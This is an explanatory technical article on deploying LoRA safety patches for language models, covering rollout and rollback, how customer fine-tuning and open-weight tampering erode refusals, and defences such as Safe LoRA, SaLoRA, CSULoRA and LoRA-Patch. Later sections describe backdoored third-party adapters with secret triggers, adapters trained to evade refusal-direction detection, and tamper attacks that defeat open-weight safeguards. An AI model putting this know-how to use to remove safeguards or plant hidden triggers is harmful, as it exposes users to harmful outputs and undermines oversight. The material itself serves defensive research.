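More attacks succeeded after training in rounds in every case, so the problem isn't specific to LoRA. Later rounds may have weakened what the model learned earlier, or the model may have had less practice on each type of attack. It's difficult to tell which, because Mou and colleagues don't say exactly how they combined the adapters from successive rounds.

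The LoRA rounds hardly reduced general ability in this test. Qwen scored 69.83% on MMLU after three rounds, compared with 69.47% after the single run. However, the successive patches gave less protection than one patch trained on all the data.

The choice of loss could fully explain why LoRA seems to handle successive rounds better than full fine-tuning in the table. Mou and colleagues used supervised refusal training for the LoRA rounds and DPO for full fine-tuning, and in their single runs with LoRA, supervised training blocked far more attacks than DPO.

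When a new failure appears, the developer should usually go back to the original base model and train a single replacement patch on the data from all earlier patches plus the new examples. This takes a few more hours of computing at most, and it avoids merging one patch on top of another, which made forgetting worse in experiments by Shuttleworth and colleagues. The developer has to keep the old data for this retraining, and has to repeat the old tests because new examples could weaken an earlier fix.

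Retraining is harder when a customer has their own adapter, since the developer may not have the customer's data. The customer can add the patch adapter to their own and test the result, or retrain their adapter on the patched model.

### Staged release and rollback

A staged release gives the patch to a small share of users first. An attached adapter suits this because the same server can handle requests with and without the patch at the same time. The server should assign each account to one version, because if it chose at random for each request, an attacker who got a refusal could repeat the prompt until it reached the unpatched model.

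This stage is good at finding over-refusal. Suppose the base model refuses 2% of harmless requests and the patch raises this to 2.5%. The developer needs about 14,000 harmless requests to each version for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level. A service with a million requests a day could collect that many from 5% of its traffic in about seven hours, but a full day would be safer because requests from the same user resemble one another.

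The same 14,000 requests provide very little evidence of how well the patch protects against attacks. If one request in a thousand is an attack, about 14 of them are attacks. At a success rate of 18%, two or three would succeed without the patch. If none succeed with the patch, that could easily be luck, so a staged release can't replace testing against attacks.

It also leaves most users on the vulnerable model for longer. For a serious failure, the developer can keep a temporary system prompt or stricter input guard in place until everyone has the patch.

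If the patch causes trouble, the developer can withdraw it by detaching the adapter. vLLM provides a command that removes a named adapter from a running server. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* describes how Dynamo, the company's serving software, loads and unloads adapters without restarting the machines that run the model. The base weights never changed, so detaching the patch restores the earlier behaviour exactly. If the patch was merged into the base weights, the server has to reload the original model.

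OpenAI took a day to return to the earlier version of GPT-4o. Detaching an adapter can be much faster, but a cautious developer might still spread the change over several hours.

Removing the patch also brings back the failure it was meant to fix, so the developer should keep the previous version of the patch and any temporary guard ready. Requests that still name the withdrawn adapter may produce errors unless the developer provides a replacement.

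Rollback is much less reliable for a patch that customers have installed themselves. The developer can publish a corrected version and ask them to install it, but some will do so late or never. A downloadable patch therefore needs more testing before release than one on the developer's own servers.

### When the base model changes

Training fits A and B to the internal vectors of one base model. A new version of that model may represent the same request with different vectors, even if its matrices have the same shapes. The old adapter could then load without an error but fail to detect attacks, or alter answers to harmless requests. A patch might still work on a lightly updated model, but only testing can show this. To prevent accidental mismatches, the developer can include a fingerprint of the correct base weights with the patch and have the installer check that the model matches it.

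An adapter's training data can still be useful after the adapter is no longer in use. Arif and colleagues trained prefixes for Llama 2 on safe responses from Aya-23, a model from a different family, and the toxic rate was 8.3%, compared with 18.3% when they used responses from a detoxified Llama 2. A developer who supports several models can therefore reuse one set of safe responses, but has to train and test a separate patch for each model.

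With version 26 of its operating systems, Apple let app developers train LoRA adapters for its on-device language model. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* explains that each version of the training toolkit matches a specific version of the model, so developers have to train an adapter for each toolkit version they want to support. Each adapter takes up about 160 MB, and Apple recommends hosting adapters on a server so that each device downloads only the one it can use. It also recommends evaluating every adapter again for each model version, including for safety.

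Apple has since ended the programme. Toolkit version 26.0.0 is the last release and doesn't work with version 27 of the operating systems. When an app developer asked about an update in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a reply apparently from Apple staff confirmed that the company no longer supports adapters as of version 27. A reply in another thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, suggested a newer framework, Core AI, instead. Any patch that depends on someone else's platform can stop working if the platform's owner ends support.

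Those adapters taught the model specialised tasks and were not safety fixes. Apple has also used adapters for its own features. *Introducing Apple’s On Device and Server Foundation Models*, an Apple post reproduced in personal notes, describes a system for quickly retraining, testing and deploying them. The technology for distributing a LoRA patch exists, but these examples don't show that any company has shipped a safety fix as an adapter. The closest known case is still OpenAI's update to its Atlas browser agent, which may or may not have used LoRA.

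Little is therefore publicly known about the commercial use of LoRA safety patches. They could be more common than the documents suggest, because a merged patch on a hosted service looks like any other model update to outsiders. If the model's weights are open, outsiders could check by subtracting the old weights from the new ones. For a merged rank-16 adapter, the difference in each matrix would have rank 16 or less, apart from rounding error.

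### A release timeline

Training takes very little of the time needed to release a patch. The table gives a possible schedule for patching a model with about 7 billion weights that runs on the developer's own servers. The training times are based on the 2.3 hours that Arif and colleagues reported for their rank-16 adapter, and the other times are assumptions.

| Step | Hours | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
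| Reproduce the failure and find out how general it is | 6 | 6 |
| Generate and check the training examples | 18 | 24 |
| Train three versions in parallel with different learning rates | 2.5 | 26.5 |
| Test automatically for attacks, over-refusal and lost ability | 6 | 32.5 |
| Have skilled testers attack the best version | 48 | 80.5 |
| Train again with the attacks they found | 2.5 | 83 |
| Repeat the automatic tests and run the final held-out test | 9 | 92 |
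| Release to 5% of accounts and compare refusals | 24 | 116 |
| Extend the release to everyone | 4 | 120 |

The whole process takes five days. Training takes 5 hours, about 4% of the total, and testing before release takes 63. A method that trained twice as fast would save only 2.5 hours. If the final test finds a serious problem, another round of training and automatic testing would add about half a day, plus the time to build a new final test.

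In an emergency, the developer could release the patch to a few accounts after the first automatic tests, at 32.5 hours, while the skilled testers continue. This is reasonable if the developer can detach the patch quickly. It would be much riskier if customers installed the patch file themselves, because the testers might find a fault after the developer has lost control of the copies.

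## How later changes undo a patch, and how to prevent it

A patch that passes its tests and reaches every user can still stop working when someone changes the model again. How easily that happens depends on who can change the weights.

| Access | What can undo the patch | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | The developer's own later updates | Re-test after every update |
| Fine-tuning through a service | The customer's training examples, even harmless ones | Control the training, correct the result, test before use |
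| Open weights | Leaving the patch off, keeping an old copy, training further | Very little after release |

A developer can weaken a safety patch by training the model further, adding a second patch that interferes with the first, or replacing the base model. The developer controls all of these changes, so re-testing after each one should catch most of the damage. Someone who can only send prompts can look for attacks that the patch misses, but can't weaken the patch itself.

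### Fine-tuning by customers

Some AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, offer fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples, the company trains a custom version of the model on its own servers, and the customer uses the result online. The customer never receives the weights, but the uploaded examples determine what the custom version learns.

Harmful training examples do the most damage. In *Jailbreak to Protect*, Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on mathematics problems mixed with various shares of harmful requests and answers, then tested it on other harmful requests. A classifier judged 75% of the responses harmful when a tenth of the training examples were harmful, and 81% when all of them were. A small share is therefore nearly as damaging as a large one, so a service that screens uploads has to catch almost all the harmful examples.

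Screening can't solve the whole problem, because harmless examples also weaken refusals. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, trained four models with LoRA on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. The table shows how often the models then gave unsafe responses to harmful requests:

| Model | Before training | After, rank 16 | After, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 23.7% | 31.7% |
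| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 15.7% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.8% | 82.5% | 71.7% |

The effect varies a great deal. When Li and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on common-sense questions instead, the unsafe rate at rank 16 was only 7.8%. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) report an ASR of 86.7% for the same model after training on Alpaca, but they counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success. GPT-4 gave the responses an average score of 2.25 on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5, so many of them were probably not very harmful. In the same paper, ordinary training on Alpaca raised the ASR of Llama 3 8B by only about 3 points. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) also found that harmless data had an inconsistent effect, so they added unsafe examples to their experiments.

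All these experiments weakened the safety training done by the models' makers, which is much more extensive than a patch, so they don't show how long a small LoRA patch would last. A patch could be more fragile, since it comes from a short training run that changes the weights only slightly. It is also easier to restore, because the developer still has the adapter and the data.

### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

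The simplest explanation is that a customer's dataset usually contains an answer to every prompt. Training on it makes the model less likely to refuse, and nothing in the data limits this change to harmless requests. If the refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens of a response, as Qi and colleagues found, a small change in how responses begin could be enough to remove them.

Li and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model by training a simple classifier on the internal vectors of the original Llama 2 7B to recognise harmful requests paired with safe responses. After LoRA fine-tuning, the same classifier was more than 10% less accurate at every layer. They interpret this to mean that later layers no longer receive the vectors that used to trigger a refusal. The classifier could also have become less accurate because the vectors had moved together, which might leave the model's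 own ability to recognise harm intact. Retraining the classifier on the new vectors would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Ham and colleagues measured whether individual examples push the weights away from safety. Let g be the direction in which an example pushes a layer's weights, and v the direction in which separate safety training had moved them. Their score is

S = (g · v)/‖v‖

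For instance, if g is (−3, 1) and v is (2, 0), S is −3, and training on that example partly reverses the safety training. On Llama 3 8B, the average score was negative for both harmful examples and mathematics problems. Ham and colleagues calculated these averages over the first 16 layers because the contrast was clearest there, so the averages probably overstate the effect on the whole model. Even so, the negative score for mathematics fits the drop in safety they measured after training on mathematics alone.

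### Correcting a finished adapter

One way to protect a model is to let the customer's training run as usual and then remove the parts of the update that seem unsafe. Safe LoRA does this without any extra data. It needs two copies of the model, one from before safety training and one from after, and calculates their difference for each matrix:

V = W(aligned) − W(unaligned)

For Llama models, the released pre-trained and chat versions can serve as the two copies. The method then assumes that an update is safe if it writes along the same output directions as V. For each matrix, it takes these steps:

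1. Compute the projected update CΔW, where ΔW is the customer's LoRA update and C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW, treating each matrix as one long vector.
3. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, leave it alone.

Inverting VᵀV is slow, so Hsu and colleagues normally use the approximation C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. The approximation took 0.009 seconds to compute, compared with 2.2 seconds for the exact version.

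| Customer's data | Llama 2 7B: ASR with LoRA | With Safe LoRA | Llama 3 8B: ASR with LoRA | With Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples only | 95.8% | 3.0% | 94.9% | 6.4% |
| Dialogue summaries and harmful examples | 45.5% | 8.8% | 20.6% | 10.3% |
| Dialogue summaries only | 9.7% | 3.9% | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Alpaca | 86.7% | 6.7% | not reported | not reported |

The original models had attack success rates (ASR) of about 3% and 7%. Safe LoRA barely affected the quality of the summaries. When the training data included harmful examples, it lowered Llama 2's score for word overlap with a reference summary from 50.7% to 49.8%.

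The geometry behind these results is less convincing. The exact C projects onto the output directions that V can produce. If V is a square matrix of full rank, it can produce all of them, so C is the identity matrix and should leave the update unchanged. The difference between two fully trained models usually has full rank. But Hsu and colleagues found that the exact version worked almost as well as the approximation, perhaps because of numerical errors in the inversion.

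The approximation isn't a true projection and can simply shrink the update. Suppose V has 0.3 and 0.4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then ‖V‖ is 0.5, and C multiplies the update's first row by 0.18 and its second by 0.32. In the test with only harmful examples, Hsu and colleagues applied C to every adapted matrix, and Llama 2 returned almost exactly to its original safety and conversation scores, as would happen if the method had erased most of the update. Erasing the update does no harm when all the training examples are harmful, but a customer with useful data would lose the training they had paid for. In the test with summaries, Hsu and colleagues therefore corrected only about 11% of the layers on Llama 2 and 35% on Llama 3.

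CSULoRA avoids some of these problems. It uses only the strongest directions of V, enough to account for 95% of its squared size, and considers input directions as well as output directions. Let P project onto the strongest output directions and Q onto the strongest input directions. The update then splits into four parts:

ΔW = PΔWQ + PΔW(I − Q) + (I − P)ΔWQ + (I − P)ΔW(I − Q)

The first part lies within V's main directions on both sides, and CSULoRA keeps all of it. It shrinks each of the other three by finding the matrix X that minimises

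½‖X − D‖² + ½λ‖X‖²

where D is the original part. The first term keeps X close to D and the second penalises its size. Setting the gradient to zero gives X − D + λX = 0, so X = D/(1 + λ). No further training is necessary.

The penalty λ for each part is its energy (the sum of its squared entries) divided by a reference value, which is the energy of the first part plus 5% of the total. If the four parts have energies of 10, 20, 20 and 50, the reference value is 10 + 5 = 15, and the penalties for the last three are 1.33, 1.33 and 3.33. CSULoRA multiplies these parts by 0.43, 0.43 and 0.23. The penalty cannot exceed 20, so at least 1/21 of every part remains. CSULoRA then finds the closest matrix of the original rank and splits it into a new A and B, which keeps the adapter file the same size.

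Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested this on two small models after training them on data in which 5% of the examples were unsafe. On Llama 3.2 3B, the ASR was 2.7% before training, 60.6% after ordinary LoRA and 1.7% after the correction. The model kept about 60% of its improvement in following instructions. On Gemma 3 4B, the correction reduced the ASR from 48.9% to 1.4%, and instruction-following improved slightly.

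These figures are excellent, but the evaluation used a list of refusal phrases to judge safety, so a response that refuses and then complies would count as safe. The evaluation also didn't cover over-refusal. CSULoRA shares Safe LoRA's main assumption, that the difference between the two copies represents safety. Most of that difference probably comes from learning to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and a recent LoRA patch would contribute very little to it. Neither method was designed to protect one narrow fix, so a developer who uses either still has to test the patched behaviour separately.

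### Controlling the training

A company that runs the fine-tuning itself has more options. The easiest is to mix refusal examples into the customer's data, and a developer with a patch already has suitable ones. When Ham and colleagues tried this with harmless mathematics data, 7.9% of responses to harmful requests were harmful, compared with 33% without the refusal examples. When half the customer's data was harmful, the figure was 66%, so the method works much better with honest customers than with malicious ones.

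The number of refusal examples also matters. When Hsu and colleagues mixed refusals into Alpaca, the attack success rate fell only from 86.7% to 80%. But by their description, they added just ten safety examples to a dataset of about 50,000, so the result is little evidence of how well a sensible proportion would work.

SaLoRA instead restricts what the adapter can write. Before training, the provider runs about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses through the model and collects the output vectors of each matrix. A singular value decomposition finds the 32 main directions of these outputs, which form the columns of a matrix U. The provider then adds a fixed matrix C after the adapter:

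h = Wx + CBAx, where C = I − UUᵀ

C removes the part of the adapter's output that lies along those 32 directions. In the earlier rank-1 example, the adapter added (8, 0, −4) to the output. If U contained only the direction (1, 0, 0), C would change this to (0, 0, −4), so the adapter would no longer change the first output value.

This restriction makes training harder, so SaLoRA also starts A and B from directions that matter for the customer's task. When Li and colleagues left this step out, the model answered common-sense questions worse than with plain LoRA. After training, they multiply B by C once so that C doesn't have to be stored, but the starting values do, which doubles the size of the adapter file. Preparation took 0.12 hours and training about three.

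After training on Alpaca at rank 16, Llama 2 7B gave unsafe responses to 3.5% of harmful requests with SaLoRA, 15.7% with Safe LoRA and 23.7% with plain LoRA. With SaLoRA, Llama 3.1 8B also stayed about as safe as it originally was when attacked with optimised suffixes. However, the harmful prompts that define U came from the same collection as the test prompts, so SaLoRA may protect less well against other kinds of harm.

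SaLoRA could be the easiest of these methods to adapt to a patch. The developer could calculate U from the patched model's outputs on the patch's attack examples, which would shield the directions the patch uses. Nobody seems to have tried this, and directions taken from a few known attacks might not cover other attacks.

### Making the model temporarily unsafe

*Jailbreak to Protect*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes the least intuitive method. Before the customer's training starts, the provider attaches an adapter that makes the model comply with harmful requests. The provider removes the adapter after the training.

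This works because a model learns little from examples of what it already does. With the usual loss, the training signal from each token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If a safe model gives the next token of a harmful answer a probability of 2%, 1 − p is 0.98. If the temporary adapter has already raised that probability to 95%, 1 − p is only 0.05. The customer's adapter therefore learns very little from the harmful examples, but it still learns the mathematics, which the temporary adapter doesn't contain.

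Ham and colleagues add a third adapter to strengthen the model's refusals. They train it in advance, with the temporary adapter attached, on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. They found that without the harmless examples, the model refused everything. They then combine the two remaining updates:

W′ = W + ½[U + (I − cQQᵀ)R]

Here U is the customer's update, R is the reinforcing update, and the columns of Q span the output directions that U uses. The constant c sets how much of R to remove along those directions so that R interferes less with the customer's task.

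The table shows how each part affected Llama 3 8B when 10% of the customer's examples were harmful:

| Temporary adapter | Reinforcing adapter | Overlap removed | Harmful responses | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 75.2% | 68.4% |
| Yes | No | No | 18.0% | 75.4% |
| No | Yes | No | 9.6% | 67.3% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 4.7% | 74.0% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 8.4% | 77.5% |

The third row matters most for a developer with a LoRA patch. Adding a safety adapter after the customer had finished training cut harmful responses from 75.2% to 9.6%, with almost no loss of performance in mathematics. Reapplying a patch after a customer's training may recover much of the lost safety. Some of the reduction could come from the factor of ½, which also halves the customer's update. An ordinary patch might also do worse than this adapter, which Ham and colleagues trained to restore refusals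 in a model that had already lost them.

Even when all the customer's examples were harmful, the complete method kept harmful responses below 9%:

| Defence | No harmful examples | 10% harmful | 50% harmful | All harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 75.2% | 80.7% | 81.0% |
| Refusal examples mixed in | 7.9% | 19.6% | 66.3% | 74.0% |
| Safe LoRA | 20.0% | 26.6% | 41.6% | 53.2% |
| Temporary and reinforcing adapters | 8.7% | 8.1% | 8.2% | 8.8% |

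The method also worked on Gemma 2 9B, where harmful responses fell from 59.1% to 3.0%, and on Qwen3 4B, where they fell from 72.2% to 5.5%. Preparing the two adapters took half an hour, and the provider can reuse them for every customer. Training then took no longer than usual.

The provider has to keep the temporary adapter secure, since anyone who obtained it could use it to switch off the model's refusals. The method could also fail on a model that resists being made unsafe, because the model would then still learn from the harmful examples. Ham and colleagues tested only models with 4 to 13 billion weights. Mathematics accuracy wouldn't reveal over-refusal, the obvious risk of adding a refusal adapter to every customer's model.

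### Choosing between the defences

The methods differ most clearly in what they require:

| Defence | When it acts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | After training | Copies of the model from before and after safety training; a threshold |
| CSULoRA | After training | The same two copies |
| Mixed-in refusals | During training | Control over the training data; enough refusal examples |
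| SaLoRA | Before and during training | Control over the training; about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses |
| Temporary and reinforcing adapters | During and after training | Control over the training; secure storage for an unsafe adapter |

It is much harder to say which method works best, because each paper found that its own method did better overall than the others it tested. In tests by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, Safe LoRA had a slightly higher attack success rate than plain LoRA on Llama 3.2 3B (62.1% versus 60.6%) but a much lower one on Gemma 3 4B (4.0% versus 48.9%). SaLoRA lowered the rate to 40.6% on Llama but raised it to 54.6% on Gemma.

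Settings may explain some of this. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used Safe LoRA's default threshold on both models, although Hsu and colleagues had found that different models need different amounts of correction. They also gave SaLoRA 64 safety examples instead of about 300. But a provider with many customers can't tune a defence by hand for each one, so sensitivity to settings is a disadvantage.

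A provider could reasonably start by mixing in refusals and restoring the patch after training, since both use material it already has. If customers might be malicious, the temporary adapter has the strongest results so far, though no independent group appears to have confirmed them.

### Holders of open weights

Developers can't impose any of these defences on someone who has the weights. That person can train the model without SaLoRA's fixed matrix, skip the correction afterwards and use any data they like. If the patch is a separate file, they don't have to install it. Merging the patch into a new release doesn't help much, because people who downloaded the earlier version can keep using it.

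The methods are still useful to a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and wants to keep it safe. Safe LoRA and CSULoRA suit this case well because model makers often publish both the pre-trained and the safety-trained weights.

A model's safeguards can resist dishonest users only if they survive deliberate changes to its weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method that trains the model against simulated attempts to remove its safeguards. The paper describes TAR as the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks in its tests, and concludes that progress on tamper resistance is possible.

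*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers on such defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers attacked the defended models, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

Hossain and colleagues then compared 21 open-weight models with up to about 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences, including TAR, circuit breakers and ReFAT. The researchers tampered with the models in nine ways, some altering the weights and others the internal vectors, and searched for the most damaging settings of each. They scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how fully, specifically and convincingly the model answered. To exclude attacks that simply broke the model, they counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test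 of general knowledge and reasoning.

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. The defences made some attacks less effective, but an attacker needs only one that works. The search for the best settings is probably one reason these results are worse than those in the original papers, since a defence can easily look strong against an attacker who uses poor settings.

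*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches a similarly negative conclusion. Researchers are still proposing new defences, such as training a model against a second network that generates harmful LoRA adapters. A developer shouldn't rely on such a defence until someone outside the original team has tried and failed to break it.

A safety patch for an open-weight model therefore protects people who want a safe model and stops accidental harm to their users. It can't take back a dangerous ability the developer has already released. If the model's answers could help someone cause serious harm, the developer has to prevent that before publishing the weights, for example by keeping the relevant knowledge out of the training data.

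### Adapters with hidden behaviour

A third-party adapter can also undo a patch. Companies often download task-specific adapters from public collections. A malicious adapter can do its task well and still contain a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt includes a secret trigger. Ordinary tests won't find the backdoor because they don't include the trigger.

*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for someone who has a trusted base model and a suspect adapter. The defence changes the model's internal vectors while the model is running and, despite its name, isn't a LoRA adapter.

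The defender runs a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the base model. The difference between the average internal vectors for the two sets gives the refusal direction at each layer. The defender then repeats this with the adapter attached. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal directions moved moderately with a clean adapter and considerably more with each of five backdoored ones. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger. But the tests included only one clean adapter, so they can't show how often clean adapters would look suspicious.

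Let b be the base model's refusal direction and c the direction with the adapter attached, both scaled to length 1. The defender removes from c the part that lies along b, and scales the remainder to length 1:

o = (c − (c · b)b)/‖c − (c · b)b‖

At each of the last eight layers, LoRA-Patch then adds 1.1b + 0.6o to the internal vector. For example, if b is (1, 0) and c is (0.6, 0.8), then o is (0, 1) and the patch adds (1.1, 0.6).

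The table shows the average ASR over five kinds of backdoor, for adapters trained on mathematics problems:

| Model | ASR without a defence | ASR with LoRA-Patch | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.8% | 39.0% | 72.3% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 40.2% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.2% | 50.1% | 59.7% | 57.4% |

Further training on clean data hardly reduced the attack success rate (ASR), in line with earlier evidence that LoRA is bad at removing backdoors. LoRA-Patch did much better and took about 15 seconds to prepare, but 39% to 50% of the triggered attacks still worked. LoRA-Patch was less effective on all three models when the adapters were trained on common-sense questions. On Mistral, it reduced the ASR only from 78.6% to 71.1%.

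An attacker who knows about the defence can weaken it further. Huo and colleagues trained backdoored adapters to keep their refusal directions close to the base model's. LoRA-Patch reduced the ASR of these adapters by an average of 21.5%, compared with 55.6% for ordinary backdoors. They would presumably also be harder to detect by comparing refusal directions.

LoRA-Patch adds the same vector whether or not the prompt is harmful. Because o always has length 1, the correction is just as large for an adapter that has barely changed. The method may therefore work mainly by making the model more likely to refuse in general. The model still solved mathematics problems, but the accuracy figures don't measure whether it refused harmless requests that sound dangerous. The method also requires control of the software that runs the model.

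LoRA-Patch can't make an untrusted adapter safe, because too many attacks still get through. A company would do better to train its own adapters, or to accept them only from a known maker who can account for the training data. A good result on ordinary safety tests is evidence only about how the model handles prompts without the trigger.

### Re-testing after every change

Because the damage varies so much between models, datasets and even training runs, a developer has to test each changed model directly rather than rely on a good result from another customer's adapter. Ham and colleagues repeated their experiments with three random seeds, and for one correction method the share of harmful responses varied by about 20 percentage points between runs that differed only in the seed.

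The following procedure combines the tests from earlier sections. It applies after customer fine-tuning, a new patch, a third-party adapter, a new base model, or a change to the weights' number format.

1. Record exactly what is running: the base weights, every adapter and its strength, the system prompt and any input guard. Keep the last version that passed.
2. Run both versions on the same tests with the same judge. These should include plain harmful requests, the attacks that the patch was meant to stop, a type of attack left out of its training, harmless look-alikes and ordinary tasks.
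3. Test with the customer's own system prompt and typical inputs as well, because a custom model may behave differently on the kind of text it was trained on.
4. Compare the results case by case, and check whether chance could explain the difference, as in the earlier test for over-refusal.
5. Read the new failures. If they are all of the type that the patch was meant to stop, the patch itself has probably weakened. If plain harmful requests also succeed, the model has lost safety more generally, and restoring the patch may not be enough.
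6. Restore the patch, mix refusals into the customer's data and train again, or correct the customer's adapter. Then repeat all the tests, including those for over-refusal and for the customer's task.
7. If the model still fails, keep the previous version in service.

Before releasing a patch, the developer can also estimate how well it will last by training several ordinary, harmless adapters on top of it. Suppose the patch cut the ASR from 18% to 1%, and harmless training raises it to 6%. The patched model has lost 5 of the 17 points it gained, or 29%. The developer can then give the unpatched model the same training and compare. If its ASR rises from 18% to 23%, the patch still lowers the ASR by 17 points, and the developer should look for a general loss of safety instead of retraining the patch.
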